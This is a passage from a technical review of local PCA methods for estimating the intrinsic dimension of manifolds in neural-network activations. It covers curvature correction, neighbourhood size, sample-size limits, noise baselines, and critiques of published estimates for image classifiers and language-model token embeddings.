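Curvature-adjusted PCA (CA-PCA) is designed to make larger neighbourhoods usable. Gilbert and O'Neill start from the threshold-free rule that compares the eigenvalues with those of a flat ball, and replace the ball with a gently curved surface. Within a fixed distance of the base point, a curved surface extends less far along its tangent space than a flat one, because part of the distance is in the normal directions. Curvature therefore lowers the tangent eigenvalues as it raises the normal ones.

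For each candidate dimension *q*, CA-PCA assumes that all the variance beyond the first *q* components comes from curvature, and adds a share of it back to each of those components:

$$\lambda_i^{(q)} = \frac{1}{r^2}\left(\lambda_i + \frac{3q+4}{q(q+4)} \sum_{j>q} \lambda_j\right), \qquad i \le q$$

Here *r* is the average distance from the base point to its *k*-th and (*k* + 1)-th neighbours. The method then picks the *q* whose corrected eigenvalues best match a flat ball, with a penalty for the variance it has attributed to curvature:

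$$\hat{d} = \underset{1 \le q \le D}{\arg\min} \left[ \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{q} \left(\frac{1}{q+2} - \lambda_i^{(q)}\right)^2} + \frac{2}{r^2}\sum_{j>q} \lambda_j \right]$$

The paper illustrates the purpose of the penalty with a neighbourhood in the plane whose rescaled eigenvalues are 0.21 and 0.15. A flat disc would have eigenvalues of 0.25 and 0.25, so the mismatch with a disc is 0.108. For a curve, the correction adds 1.4 × 0.15 to the first eigenvalue, giving 0.42 against an ideal 0.333, a mismatch of 0.087. Without the penalty, the method would therefore choose a curve, although a curve with so much sideways variance would have to bend very sharply. The penalty adds 0.30 to the curve's mismatch, so the method chooses the disc and estimates a dimension of 2.

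The size of the correction is partly a guess. Gilbert and O'Neill had to relate two measures of curvature that have no fixed relation, so they used the value that holds on average when surfaces bend up or down at random. They then doubled the correction to account for a term they had left out.

On the noiseless circle, CA-PCA returns 1 until the arc covers about 240 degrees, compared with 100 degrees for the 95 per cent rule. Most of this gain comes from the comparison with a flat ball, which returns 1 until about 270 degrees even without the correction. The correction is more useful when a curve bends into many dimensions. On 100 points from the eight-dimensional curve, both methods overestimated as *k* grew, but CA-PCA gave the lower estimate at every *k*. Gilbert and O'Neill rendered 200 images of an aeroplane turning about one axis, each with 124,416 pixels. Both methods gave close to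 1 for small *k*, but beyond 13 neighbours the uncorrected estimate rose sharply, while CA-PCA stayed between 1 and about 2.

The CA-PCA correction has done badly on other data with many coordinates. For 698 images of a head, whose expected dimension is 3, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux got 25.7 from CA-PCA and 10.1 from local PCA with the Fukunaga–Olsen rule. For handwritten digits, where they expected 8 to 11, the figures were 84.7 and 15.4. They suspect that many small eigenvalues add up and distort both estimates. In later work on local graph structure, they note that CA-PCA assumes noiseless data. Activations have thousands of coordinates and a lot of unrelated variation, so CA-PCA seems unlikely to help with them unless the analyst first reduces the noise, for example by averaging.

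### Plotting the estimate against *k*

The curvature and noise of a feature manifold are usually unknown in advance, so the usual advice is to estimate the dimension for many values of *k* and look for a plateau, a range over which the estimate stays the same. Gilbert and O'Neill present most of their results as plots of estimated dimension against *k*. They do not claim that any *k* is best, but suggest 10 to 25 neighbours for CA-PCA on low-dimensional manifolds and 30 to 50 on higher-dimensional ones, and note that plain local PCA seems to need more.

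In the physics paper *Machine Learning the Conformal Manifold of Holographic CFT2's*, Duboeuf, Eloy and Larios (2025) estimated the dimension of a set of solutions to equations in five variables. They produced 100,000 numerical solutions, ran local PCA around each with 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 neighbours, and counted the components needed for 99 per cent of the variance. They then plotted a histogram of the counts for each neighbourhood size.

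The most common count was 3 for every *k*. With 5 neighbours, a noticeable fraction of points gave 2, which Duboeuf and colleagues attribute to having too few neighbours to fill three directions. From 20 neighbours upwards, more and more points gave 4 or 5 because the neighbourhoods were no longer local. Duboeuf and colleagues later found exact equations showing that the solutions form a three-dimensional family, so the count of 3 was correct in this case, although the points had almost no noise and only five coordinates.

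Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux give a procedure for finding a plateau. It computes the dimension estimate for each *k* in a list, takes the standard deviation of each group of three consecutive estimates, and selects the group that varies least. If no group is clearly flatter than the others, it uses the whole list. They describe the group size and the cut-off for "clearly flatter" as heuristic.

A plateau can also form at the wrong value. On the noiseless circle, the 95 per cent dimension is 1 until the neighbourhood holds 28 per cent of the points, and 2 from there on, so the longer plateau gives the span dimension. Choosing the plateau at smaller *k* gives the correct dimension in this case, but it fails when the noise length is 10 per cent of the radius, because no neighbourhood then gives 1. The ideal count starts high, falls to 2 when the arc reaches about 90 degrees, and stays there up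 to the full circle, so the only plateau is at 2 even though the curve is one-dimensional.

Plotting each eigenvalue against the radius on logarithmic axes can reveal this error. Noise gives a flat line, a tangent direction a slope of about 2, and curvature a slope of about 4. On the circle, widening the arc from 90 to 180 degrees multiplies the variance along the tangent by 2.8 and the variance across it by 12. A second component that grows so much faster than the first is more likely to come from curvature than from a second dimension. The horizontal axis needs to be the radius rather than *k*, because the relationship between the two depends on the intrinsic dimension.

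### A fixed number of neighbours or a fixed radius

If the activations are equally dense everywhere on the manifold, fixing *k* and fixing the radius amount to much the same thing. In text they seldom are, because some values of a concept come up far more often than others. Where the density is ρ, a ball of radius *h* contains about

$$k = \rho\, v_d\, h^d$$

points, where *v*_d is the volume of the *d*-dimensional unit ball. With *k* fixed, the radius grows as the density falls. On a curve, a region with a tenth of the density has neighbourhoods ten times as long, and the share of variance from curvature, which grows as *h*², becomes 100 times as large. On a 5-dimensional manifold, the radius grows only 1.6 times and the share 2.5 times. A fixed *k* is therefore riskiest on the one-dimensional manifolds that researchers most often report in language models.

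With a fixed radius, the effect of curvature depends only on the local curvature, but the number of neighbours varies. A point in a sparse region may have too few neighbours to show all *d* directions, or none at all. Noise makes this worse by keeping most pairs of activations at least some minimum distance apart, so a radius below that minimum includes almost no neighbours.

Uneven density can also lower the estimate. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux sampled 500 points unevenly from a 10-dimensional sphere, local PCA with the Fukunaga–Olsen rule gave 5.8 on average, compared with 10.1 for even sampling. They explain that a neighbourhood in a sparse region can include a few distant points, which dominate the largest components and make the other directions look negligible. On the helix, uneven sampling improved the estimate from 2.75 to 1.61, probably because most base points lay in the dense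 parts, where neighbourhoods are short.

Kaslovsky and Meyer argue against using the same number of neighbours or the same radius everywhere, because curvature and noise can also vary from place to place. On a noisy two-dimensional surface, a small fixed radius gave randomly oriented tangent planes, and a large one gave tilted planes wherever the surface curved. Choosing the radius separately at each point gave accurate planes almost everywhere, except in a small region of very high curvature. This method used their bound, which requires knowing *d*.

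An analyst who does not know *d* can fix *k*, record the distance from each base point to its *k*-th neighbour, and compare the component counts from the tightest and widest neighbourhoods. If the counts are higher in the widest neighbourhoods, the likely cause is curvature, and a smaller *k* or more activations from the sparse regions should lower them. If they are higher in the tightest neighbourhoods, the cause is more likely to be noise.

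## How many activations are needed

A local PCA estimate depends on *k*, the number of neighbours in each PCA, and *n*, the number of activations from which the neighbours are drawn. If *k* is too small, the analysis can't show all the dimensions. If *n* is too small, the *k* nearest neighbours spread over a wide stretch of the manifold and are no longer local.

### The limit set by *k*

The 95 per cent dimension can't exceed *k* − 1, because *k* centred neighbours span at most *k* − 1 dimensions. Twenty neighbours from a 25-dimensional manifold will therefore give an estimate of 19 or less.

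The limit also makes some results look more meaningful than they are. With 50 neighbours, pure noise would give an estimate of about 46, which seems low for activations with 4,096 coordinates.

### The estimate on pure noise

Suppose the *k* points have no structure, and each of their D coordinates is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². The true eigenvalues are all σ², but in a finite sample some come out larger than others. When *k* and D are both large, the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, describes how they spread. With γ = D/*k*, the share of the D eigenvalues near a nonzero value λ has density

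$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\sigma^2\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt{\gamma}\right)^2$$

The 95 per cent rule adds up variance, so each eigenvalue counts in proportion to its size. Multiplying the eigenvalue density *f* by λ cancels the λ in the denominator and leaves only the square root, whose graph between λ₋ and λ₊ is a semicircle up to vertical scale. The rule keeps the largest eigenvalues until they hold 95 per cent of the variance, so the cutoff is the point with 5 per cent of the semicircle's area to its left.

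To find that point, write λ = σ²(1 + γ + 2√γ cos θ), so that θ runs from 0 at the largest eigenvalue to π at the smallest. The share of the area between 0 and θ is

$$\frac{\theta - \sin\theta\cos\theta}{\pi} = 0.95, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \theta \approx 2.507$$

This angle is the same for every *k* and D. The number of eigenvalues above the cut does depend on them. With as many points as dimensions, γ is 1 and *f*(λ)dλ becomes (1 − cos θ)dθ/π, so the share of eigenvalues that the rule counts is

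$$\frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^{2.507} (1 - \cos t)\, dt = \frac{\theta - \sin\theta}{\pi} \approx 0.61$$

For 4,096 points of noise that varies equally in all 4,096 dimensions, the 95 per cent threshold gives a dimension of about 2,500. With unlimited data, it would give 3,892.

With fewer points than dimensions, the same integral has a longer denominator. Writing *c* = (*k* − 1)/D, where the 1 allows for subtracting the mean, the noise baseline is

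$$(k-1) \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^{2.507} \frac{\sin^2 t}{1 + c + 2\sqrt{c}\cos t}\, dt$$

For 50 points in 4,096 dimensions, the integral term is 0.939, and 0.939 × 49 is about 46. Other values of *k* give these baselines:

| Noise points, *k* | 95 per cent dimension at D = 4,096 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18 |
| 50 | 46 |
| 100 | 92 |
| 200 | 184 |
| 500 | 449 |
| 1,000 | 862 |
| 4,096 | about 2,500 |

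When *k* is far below D, the baseline is slightly above 0.9*k*. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each new point adds a direction with about as much variance as the others.

An estimate on real activations that rises in proportion to *k* is therefore a warning sign, but it does not rule out a manifold. Suppose that a one-dimensional concept accounts for 60 per cent of the variance in a neighbourhood and isotropic noise accounts for the rest. The first component then captures the concept, but reaching 95 per cent still requires enough further components to cover most of the noise. The estimate is about 42 with 50 neighbours and 83 with 100, even though the concept has only one dimension.

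### How many neighbours it takes to count real directions

Sampling error matters even without noise. If the points vary equally in *d* directions, the smallest of the *d* sample eigenvalues is about (1 − √(*d*/*k*))² times its true value, by the lower limit of the Marchenko–Pastur law. The total is about *d* times the true value. The 95 per cent rule counts the smallest direction only if it holds more than a twentieth of the total, which requires

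$$k > \frac{d}{\left(1 - \sqrt{d/20}\right)^2}$$

This is only a rough guide, since the law describes large samples. It gives 5 neighbours for two dimensions, about 20 for five, 117 for ten and 836 for fifteen. With 50 neighbours, data that vary equally in ten directions typically give a count of 9. From 20 dimensions upwards no *k* is large enough, because the 95 per cent rule leaves out at least one direction even with unlimited data.

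The number of neighbours, *k*, is seldom a problem for the one- and two-dimensional manifolds that researchers usually report. But for a ten-dimensional manifold, an analyst needs more than a hundred neighbours, all within a region small enough that the manifold is nearly flat there.

### Why the total grows so fast with the dimension

Suppose the manifold is a flat *d*-dimensional ball of radius R with activations spread evenly through it. The fraction of them within distance *h* of the centre is (*h*/R)^*d*, so having *k* neighbours within that distance takes

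$$n = k\left(\frac{R}{h}\right)^{d}$$

activations in all. Fifty neighbours within a tenth of the radius require about 5,000 activations when *d* is 2, and 5 × 10¹¹ when *d* is 10. Language models can produce activations cheaply, but 500 billion of them at 4,096 numbers each would take up several petabytes even at two bytes per number.

In a realistic sample of 100,000 activations, the formula implies that the 50 nearest to the centre extend out to about 2 per cent of the radius when *d* is 2, and to about 47 per cent when *d* is 10. PCA on the 50 neighbours in the 10-dimensional case is hardly more local than PCA on the whole set.

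This growth affects other estimators too. Grillet and Souto (2022), in *Effective Estimation of the Dimension of a Manifold from Random Samples*, recall two older rules of thumb, one asking for at least 10^*d* measurements and the other for a large multiple of 10^(*d*/2). They then work out explicit sample sizes for an estimator that counts pairs of points. If N(ε) is the number of pairs at most ε apart, it grows roughly as ε^*d*, so two distances are enough to estimate *d*:

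$$\hat{d} = \text{the whole number nearest to } \frac{\log N(\varepsilon_1) - \log N(\varepsilon_2)}{\log \varepsilon_1 - \log \varepsilon_2}$$

Their guarantee of 90 per cent success depends on the manifold's volume and reach. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than this to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius. For a product of *d* unit circles, which is a *d*-dimensional torus, their formulas give the sizes in the last column.

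| *d* | Points for 50 neighbours within a tenth of a ball's radius | Grillet and Souto's guarantee on a torus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 62 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 459 |
| 4 | 500,000 | 18,262 |
| 10 | 5 × 10¹¹ | about 4 × 10⁹ |

The guarantee is conservative. By a rougher argument, which Grillet and Souto's simulations support, 1,958 points are enough for pair counting on the four-dimensional torus. At that sample size, each point has on average only about half a neighbour within 0.54, the larger of the two distances. Pair counting still works because it pools pairs from the whole manifold, but local PCA needs many points in one place. Getting 50 neighbours within 0.54 would take about 186,000 points. With 1,958 points, the 50 nearest neighbours would reach about 1.7 along the surface, further than the radius of the circles. In their comparison at such sample sizes, pair counting seemed to do better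 than local PCA, at least in the implementations they tried.

Local PCA can use far wider neighbourhoods on a gently curved manifold. On a noiseless 20-dimensional sphere, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux got an average estimate of 19.8 from only 500 points, using local PCA with the Fukunaga–Olsen rule. A maximum likelihood estimator based on distances gave 13.5. With 500 points in 20 dimensions, neighbourhoods can't be small, but the error stays small because a sphere bends in only one direction. The exponential growth in *n* matters most when a manifold of several dimensions bends sharply or into many directions.

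### Why the chance of error can still fall exponentially

Statistical theory seems to give a much more hopeful answer. Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2016), in *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold*, study the probability that the best possible estimator gets the dimension wrong on the least favourable manifold. For noiseless points on manifolds with limited curvature, they bound this probability R*ₙ* for large *n* by

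$$C_1^{\,n}\, n^{-2n} \;\le\; R_n \;\le\; C_2^{\,n}\, n^{-n/(D-1)}$$

Both bounds eventually fall faster than exponentially as *n* grows. In an earlier model that includes noise, the error falls exponentially. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux cite the result as showing that the problem becomes exponentially easier with more data.

The required *n* can still grow exponentially in *d*, because the bounds describe how fast the error falls once the sample is large enough, and the constants determine how large that is. The constant C₂ depends on the ambient dimension and the reach. If it were only 2, the upper bound would stay above 1, and so be uninformative, until *n* passed 2^(D−1). For D = 4,096, that number has more than 1,200 digits. The best estimator may need far fewer points, but the theorem doesn't establish this. The upper bound also comes from a method based on the shortest path through all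 the points, not from local PCA.

The theorem on the cumulative-variance rule by Lim and colleagues separates the two effects more clearly. For neighbourhoods of radius *r* and a probability of failure δ, it requires

$$\frac{n\,r^{d}}{\log n} \;\ge\; A \log\left(\frac{14D}{\delta}\right)$$

where A depends on the manifold, the threshold and how evenly the points are spread. Halving the radius on a ten-dimensional manifold multiplies the requirement by about 1,000. Reducing δ from 10 per cent to one in a million, for points in a plane, only about triples it. So reaching a sample that works at all is expensive, but making it very reliable from there costs little.

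The theorem does not help much with choosing *n* in practice. Its condition on the threshold rules out a 95 per cent rule in 4,096 dimensions, as explained above. The theorem does cover a circle of radius 1 in the plane, where its formulas give about 8 × 10¹⁶ points for a 10 per cent chance of failure. Grillet and Souto guarantee the same success rate on the same circle with 62 points, though for a different estimator. The gap comes mostly from generous constants in the theorem's proof, so an analyst has to use simulations and the data to find out how many points are needed.

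### Sample size in simulations

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested the effect of sample size on a noiseless 5-dimensional sphere. They kept *k* at 100 for local PCA and increased *n* from 200 to 10,000, so each neighbourhood shrank from half of the sphere to 1 per cent of it. As *n* grew, the estimates from all eight methods tested moved towards 5 and varied less between samples. Curvature-adjusted PCA approached 5 at a much smaller *n* than local PCA did.

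Their local PCA again used the Fukunaga–Olsen rule, which overcounts the dimension of this sphere once a neighbourhood covers about 3 per cent of it. The 95 per cent rule doesn't overcount until a neighbourhood covers 43 per cent. With 100 neighbours, staying below these limits takes roughly 3,300 points under the Fukunaga–Olsen rule and about 230 under the 95 per cent rule. The effect should have the same direction under the 95 per cent rule, but the sample sizes don't carry over.

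In a larger comparison they used 500 and 2,000 points from each of 18 manifolds, with and without Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 per coordinate. These are some of the average local PCA estimates:

| Manifold | True dimension | 500 points | 2,000 points | 500 noisy | 2,000 noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus | 2 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.52 |
| Cylinder | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.93 | 4.00 |
| Swiss roll | 2 | 2.99 | 2.03 | 2.99 | 2.13 |
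| Deformed sphere | 3 | 5.83 | 3.11 | 5.90 | 3.85 |

The deformed sphere bends into all six dimensions of its space. Local PCA estimates the sphere's dimension as nearly six from 500 points and close to three from 2,000 clean points.

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux conclude that a larger sample does not improve performance when there is noise. Their conclusion fits the torus and the cylinder, but in the other two rows the estimates on noisy data improved a great deal. The trade-off between noise and curvature probably explains the difference, since more data helps when curvature causes most of the error and hurts when noise does. Individual activations contain so much unrelated variation that collecting more of them without also increasing *k* may well make the estimate worse.

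The spread between repeated samples did not reveal these errors. On the noisy deformed sphere with 500 points, the estimates averaged 5.90, almost twice the true dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

### Correcting the participation ratio

For the participation ratio there is a formula for the error due to sample size. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, treat a table of activations as a random part of a much larger one, with P of its rows (inputs) and Q of its columns (units, or coordinates). The ratio computed from the part is then related to the true one by

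$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

For a true value of 100, 50 inputs and 4,096 units, the right-hand side is 0.020 + 0.0002 + 0.010, so the estimate from the sample is about 33. Getting within 10 per cent of the true value takes about 1,150 inputs. The smallest of the three numbers (the true value, the number of inputs and the number of units) has the most influence on the estimate. A true value of 2 would therefore be estimated nearly correctly from 50 inputs, although the approximation assumes that all three numbers are large.

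The 1/P term comes from comparing activations with themselves. For centred activations **x** and **y** from two independent inputs, the true ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}} = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}\|^2\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y})^2\right]}$$

The usual calculation finds the denominator by averaging over all P² pairs in the sample, including the P pairs that match an activation with itself. The dot product of an activation with itself is its squared length, which is far larger than the dot product of two unrelated activations. Including these self-pairs therefore makes the denominator too large and the ratio too small.

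The formula also assumes that all activations have about the same length, and that all columns do too. If activation lengths vary widely, P is in effect multiplied by the effective fraction of inputs with large activations. For example, if 1 per cent of the activations held nearly all the squared length, a sample of 1,000 activations would count as about 10. This is another reason to remove massive activations first.

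Chun and colleagues correct the error by averaging only over distinct inputs and distinct units. This makes the estimates of the numerator and denominator unbiased, leaving only a small bias in their ratio. On artificial data with 50 true dimensions, the corrected ratio stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

They also tested the corrected ratio on a Llama 3 model with 4,096 units per layer, using the last-token activations of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When they drew random subsets of the sentences, the usual ratio depended strongly on the size of the subset, but the corrected one hardly changed. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the usual ratio was far too low in every layer, although it still followed the same overall pattern, rising towards the middle layers and then falling. Correcting for the number of units made almost no difference, as expected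 when every unit in the layer is available.

That test measured the whole set of activations. For a local estimate, Chun and colleagues keep only the points in a ball of chosen radius around a base point, compute the corrected ratio there, and average over base points. The formula needs at least four distinct points in each ball. On artificial curved data with noise, the estimate approached the true local dimension as the radius shrank. The uncorrected ratio was too low when a ball held few points, and TwoNN, which estimates dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours, was much too high.

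The resistance to noise depends on having two recordings of each input with independent noise, which averages out when one multiplies the recordings together. Neuroscientists can get these by showing an animal the same picture twice, but a language model gives the same activation each time it processes the same text. An analyst might instead pair two texts that express the same value of a concept but are otherwise unrelated. Chun and colleagues did not try this, and they did not apply the local version to a language model.

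The correction applies only to the participation ratio. The 95 per cent dimension has a similar error, but no equally simple formula corrects it. If the activations vary equally in 100 directions, the 95 per cent dimension is 95 with unlimited data. With only fifty activations, it is about 38, according to the noise-baseline formula with D set to 100. Reporting the corrected participation ratio next to the 95 per cent dimension would at least show whether the sample size is lowering the estimate.

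### Checking whether the sample is large enough

Most checks repeat the estimate on part of the data. Chun and colleagues describe a common version, in which researchers plot the estimate against sample size, look for it to level off, and sometimes extrapolate if it does not. In local PCA, keeping *k* fixed while removing activations widens the neighbourhoods, so the result mixes sampling error with the effects of curvature and noise. Reducing *k* in proportion to the number of activations keeps each neighbourhood about the same size and changes only how densely the points fill it.

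An analyst with 10,000 activations and 100 neighbours could repeat the estimate with 5,000 activations and 50 neighbours, then with 2,500 and 25. Pure noise in 4,096 dimensions would give estimates of about 92, 46 and 23. An estimate of 3 at all three sizes would be good evidence that the number of neighbours, *k*, is not limiting the result.

Resampling can also provide an interval for the average count. The standard bootstrap, which draws *n* activations with replacement, works badly because it creates duplicates. Each activation it selects appears 1.6 times on average, so 50 neighbours contain only about 32 distinct points, and local PCA can find at most about 31 dimensions in them. Drawing random halves of the sample without replacement avoids duplicates. For a simple average, the standard deviation across halves matches the standard error of the full sample, and for local PCA it should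 be a reasonable approximation. The analyst should draw whole documents or prompts, since tokens from one text resemble each other, and should repeat the neighbour search in each half.

Comparing the two halves of a single split is a quicker version of the same check. If the estimates are mostly 2 in one half and mostly 5 in the other, the sample is too small or too uneven. Agreement shows only that the estimate is stable, and a stable estimate can be wrong, as the deformed sphere shows.

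A stricter test is to compute principal components from 25 of the 50 neighbours and measure how much of the variance they explain in the other 25, after centring each group on its own mean. In pure noise, the 24 components explain all the variance in the first group but only 24/4,096, or 0.6 per cent, in the second. A component that follows a real direction of the manifold explains a similar share in both. The test can reveal a few real directions even when noise has raised the dimension estimated at the 95 per cent threshold to 40.

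Finally, the analyst can run the same procedure on random points, with the same *n*, *k*, D and preprocessing, and compare the result with the real estimate. Researchers have reported baselines of this kind for token embeddings. Isotropic noise is a weak baseline because the variance of real activations is always uneven. Fifty points of noise confined to 100 directions give an estimate of 38 dimensions, well below the 46 for noise in all 4,096, and this difference could be mistaken for evidence of a manifold. Gaussian points with the same covariance matrix as the full set of activations are a fairer baseline because they keep the uneven variance but remove any curved structure. If the real neighbourhoods give about the same estimate as these points, the estimate provides no evidence of local structure beyond what a global PCA already shows.

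## What the method has found in trained networks

Researchers first counted local dimensions in image classifiers. Their results ranged from about 8 to about 60,000, largely because they used different counting rules.

### Image classifiers

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Local Dimension of Deep Manifold*, studied VGG19, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. To get neighbours for a photograph of a Persian cat, a container ship or a volcano, they made thousands of slightly altered copies by cropping it, rotating it or adding random noise to every pixel, instead of searching for existing neighbours. They kept the copies that VGG19 still put in the same category with a probability above 0.99, and computed the singular values of the resulting activations.

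Zhang and colleagues set the dimension at the point where one singular value was more than 100,000 times the next. In a layer with 4,096 units, this gave average dimensions of 1,580 for cats, 1,577 for ships and 2,163 for volcanoes. The final layer has 1,000 units and showed no such drop, so they took its dimension to be 1,000. In a much earlier layer with 100,352 units, the dimension was about 60,000. They concluded that the dimension falls quickly through the network and that their results support the low-dimensional manifold hypothesis.

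A 100,000-fold drop in singular value is a ten-billion-fold drop in variance, so the rule counts practically every direction in which the activations vary at all. Random pixel noise also changes a photograph in ways that real photographs of cats don't vary. The count therefore measures how many directions a layer responds to, and is little evidence of how cats vary. It may partly reflect how many units were active, since a unit that stays at zero for every noisy copy can't add a direction.

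The figure of 60,000 also assumes that the dimensions of separate feature maps (grids of units that apply the same filter at different places in the image) can be added together. Zhang and colleagues used roughly 8,000 copies, which can't span 60,000 dimensions, so they computed a dimension for each of the layer's 512 feature maps and added them up. They checked this assumption in the same layer, but only for up to ten maps at a time.

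A year later, three members of the same team used a variance threshold instead. In *Curvature-based Comparison of Two Neural Networks*, Yu, Long and Hopcroft (2018) compared two copies of AlexNet, an older image classifier, that differed only in their random starting values. They treated each colour channel of a photograph as a matrix and set its 1 to 22 smallest singular values to zero, which gave 22³, or 10,648, nearly identical images. The activations for these images were less than 0.9 apart in layer 6, compared with about 320 for two random photographs. They then counted the principal components needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance.

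For 150 photographs of goldfish, the two networks gave almost the same averages, such as 11.78 and 11.63 in layer 6. The paper also lists the average rank of the activation matrices, which is the number of directions with any variance. These are the figures for the first network:

| Layer | 90 per cent dimension | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.8 | 738 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 865 |
| 8 | 7.8 | 1,000 |

The 90 per cent dimension falls towards the output, which Yu and colleagues interpret as the network using fewer essential features in later layers. The rank of the same activations rises, however, so counting every direction, as Zhang and colleagues did, would show the opposite trend.

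These counts also depend partly on how Yu and colleagues made the images. Three whole numbers determine each image, but every further singular value they remove changes the image in a new perpendicular direction, so the images follow paths that turn at each step. If all the steps had the same length, PCA on the images themselves would need 16 components for 90 per cent of the variance. The real steps are unequal, so 16 is only a rough guide. Still, a count of 12 in layer 6 is not good evidence that goldfish occupy a 12-dimensional manifold. The fall from layer 6 to layer 8 is better evidence about the network, because both counts come from the same images.

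### Text classifiers with a predictable dimension

The recurrent text classifiers of Aitken and colleagues are a better test because theory predicts the dimension, which is N − 1 for N exclusive classes. A 95 per cent threshold on the whole set of points and the global participation ratio came closest to this prediction.

The local measure did worse. Aitken and colleagues computed it by picking random points, running PCA on each point and its *k* nearest neighbours, and averaging the participation ratios. The result shows that making an estimate local can reduce its accuracy when the manifold is flat. They did not test the local 95 per cent dimension, so the result doesn't show that it would have failed.

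They also tested a task with a different predicted dimension, in which a text can have several labels at once. The network has to track the evidence for each label separately, so N labels should need N dimensions. For two independent labels, the hidden states filled a square, rather than the line predicted for two exclusive classes, and two components held nearly all the variance.

The dimension also depended on training. A strong penalty on large weights (regularisation) could reduce it, and a weak one could increase it. So the dimension estimated from the variance in a trained network need not match the one the task suggests.

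### Token embeddings at 95 per cent

The most direct use of the 95 per cent rule in language models is on token embeddings, a model's input vectors. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) applied local PCA to a token's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary and defined the token's intrinsic dimension as the number of components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance. The preprint uses neighbourhoods of 1,200 tokens.

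They report the results for 14 tokens from GPT2-medium, whose embeddings have 1,024 coordinates, along with two random baselines. Here are eight of the tokens, with some of the neighbours they list:

| Base point | 95 per cent dimension | Some nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 508 | 57, 58, 54, 55 |
| 450 | 531 | 550, 850, 460, 475 |
| police | 577 | cops, Officers, NYPD |
| Nissan | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota |
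| Random vectors, with token embeddings as neighbours | 605 ± 7.3 | ranch, aval, neighb |
| Points in a random cloud, with neighbours from the cloud | 611 ± 0 | none |
| Pharma | 613 | Pharmaceutical, Drug, Doctors |
| z | 616 | Z, ze, zag |
| acial | 626 | racial, acebook, aces |
| oit | 635 | Ire, mathemat, yip |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the embeddings have low intrinsic dimensions, which suggests that they lie on a lower-dimensional manifold. They also conclude that tokens with lower dimensions have neighbours with related meanings. Numbers have the lowest dimensions, and word fragments have the highest.

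### Is 508 a low dimension?

The baselines in the same table count against the first conclusion. Seven of the 14 tokens have a lower dimension than both baselines, and the other seven have a higher one than both. The dimension for "Nissan" is only 6 below the baseline for random vectors, within the spread of 7.3. Even the lowest value, 508, is only 16 per cent below that baseline and about half the ambient dimension.

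The random-vector baseline is the more informative of the two. It starts from meaningless points, but their neighbours are real token embeddings, so it shows roughly what the procedure returns for tokens with little in common. Half of the tokens in the table score no better than this baseline.

The random-cloud baseline is harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues do not explain the value they report or state how many points the whole cloud contained. They report 611, averaged over 1,000 points, with no spread between base points. The noise-baseline formula given earlier predicts about 617 for 1,000 Gaussian points in 1,024 dimensions and about 672 for 1,200 points.

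All 14 tokens have counts below 672. If that is the right figure for structureless points, the result would support the manifold claim only slightly, because uneven variance across the whole vocabulary would also lower the count below that of a round cloud.

The PCA also uses very wide neighbourhoods of 1,200 tokens each, or 2.4 per cent of a vocabulary of about 50,000. The table lists only six to sixteen neighbours for each token, and these look convincing for "police" or "Nissan". There are fewer than 1,200 car makers, so the full neighbourhood of "Nissan" must contain many unrelated tokens, whose variation also contributes to the dimension count.

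Smaller neighbourhoods necessarily give lower estimates. At 100 neighbours, the estimates are roughly 60 to 85 for GPT2-medium and 72 to 88 for Llama3-3B, while the formula gives pure-noise baselines of about 90 and 92 respectively. The most coherent GPT2-medium tokens are about a third below the noise baseline, a clearer departure than at 1,200 neighbours. Lee and colleagues do not report the random-vector baseline at this size, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the token's own neighbourhood and how much from the uneven variance of the embeddings in general.

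### The case for relative values

Lee and colleagues are less interested in the absolute counts, which are sensitive to the number of neighbours and the threshold, than in how tokens compare with one another. They tried 500, 1,200 and 2,000 neighbours and thresholds of 80, 90 and 95 per cent. With all of these settings, tokens with lower counts had more coherent neighbours.

To test this beyond a few examples, they used ConceptNet, a graph that links related concepts. For each token *x*, they took the 50 nearest tokens and measured how many links separate each one from *x*, counting anything beyond five links as five:

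$$\mathrm{SCS}(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\frac{\min\big(d(x, x_i),\, 5\big)}{5}$$

Here *d* is the number of links on the shortest path. A token with a direct link to all 50 neighbours has a semantic coherence score (SCS) of 0.8, and a token with no neighbour closer than five links has a score of 0. If low dimension goes with coherent meaning, the rank correlation between the two should be negative. For 500 random tokens in each model, it was:

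| Neighbours used for the dimension | GPT2-medium | Llama3-3B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.67 | −0.45 | 0.22 |
| 300 | −0.63 | −0.46 | 0.10 |
| 500 | −0.59 | −0.37 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | −0.56 | −0.18 | 0.02 |

The relative claim holds up well in GPT2-medium. In Llama3-3B it depends on the neighbourhood size and mostly fails by 1,000 neighbours, fewer than the 1,200 used for the main table. This makes sense if coherent groups are small, because a large neighbourhood mixes them with other tokens.

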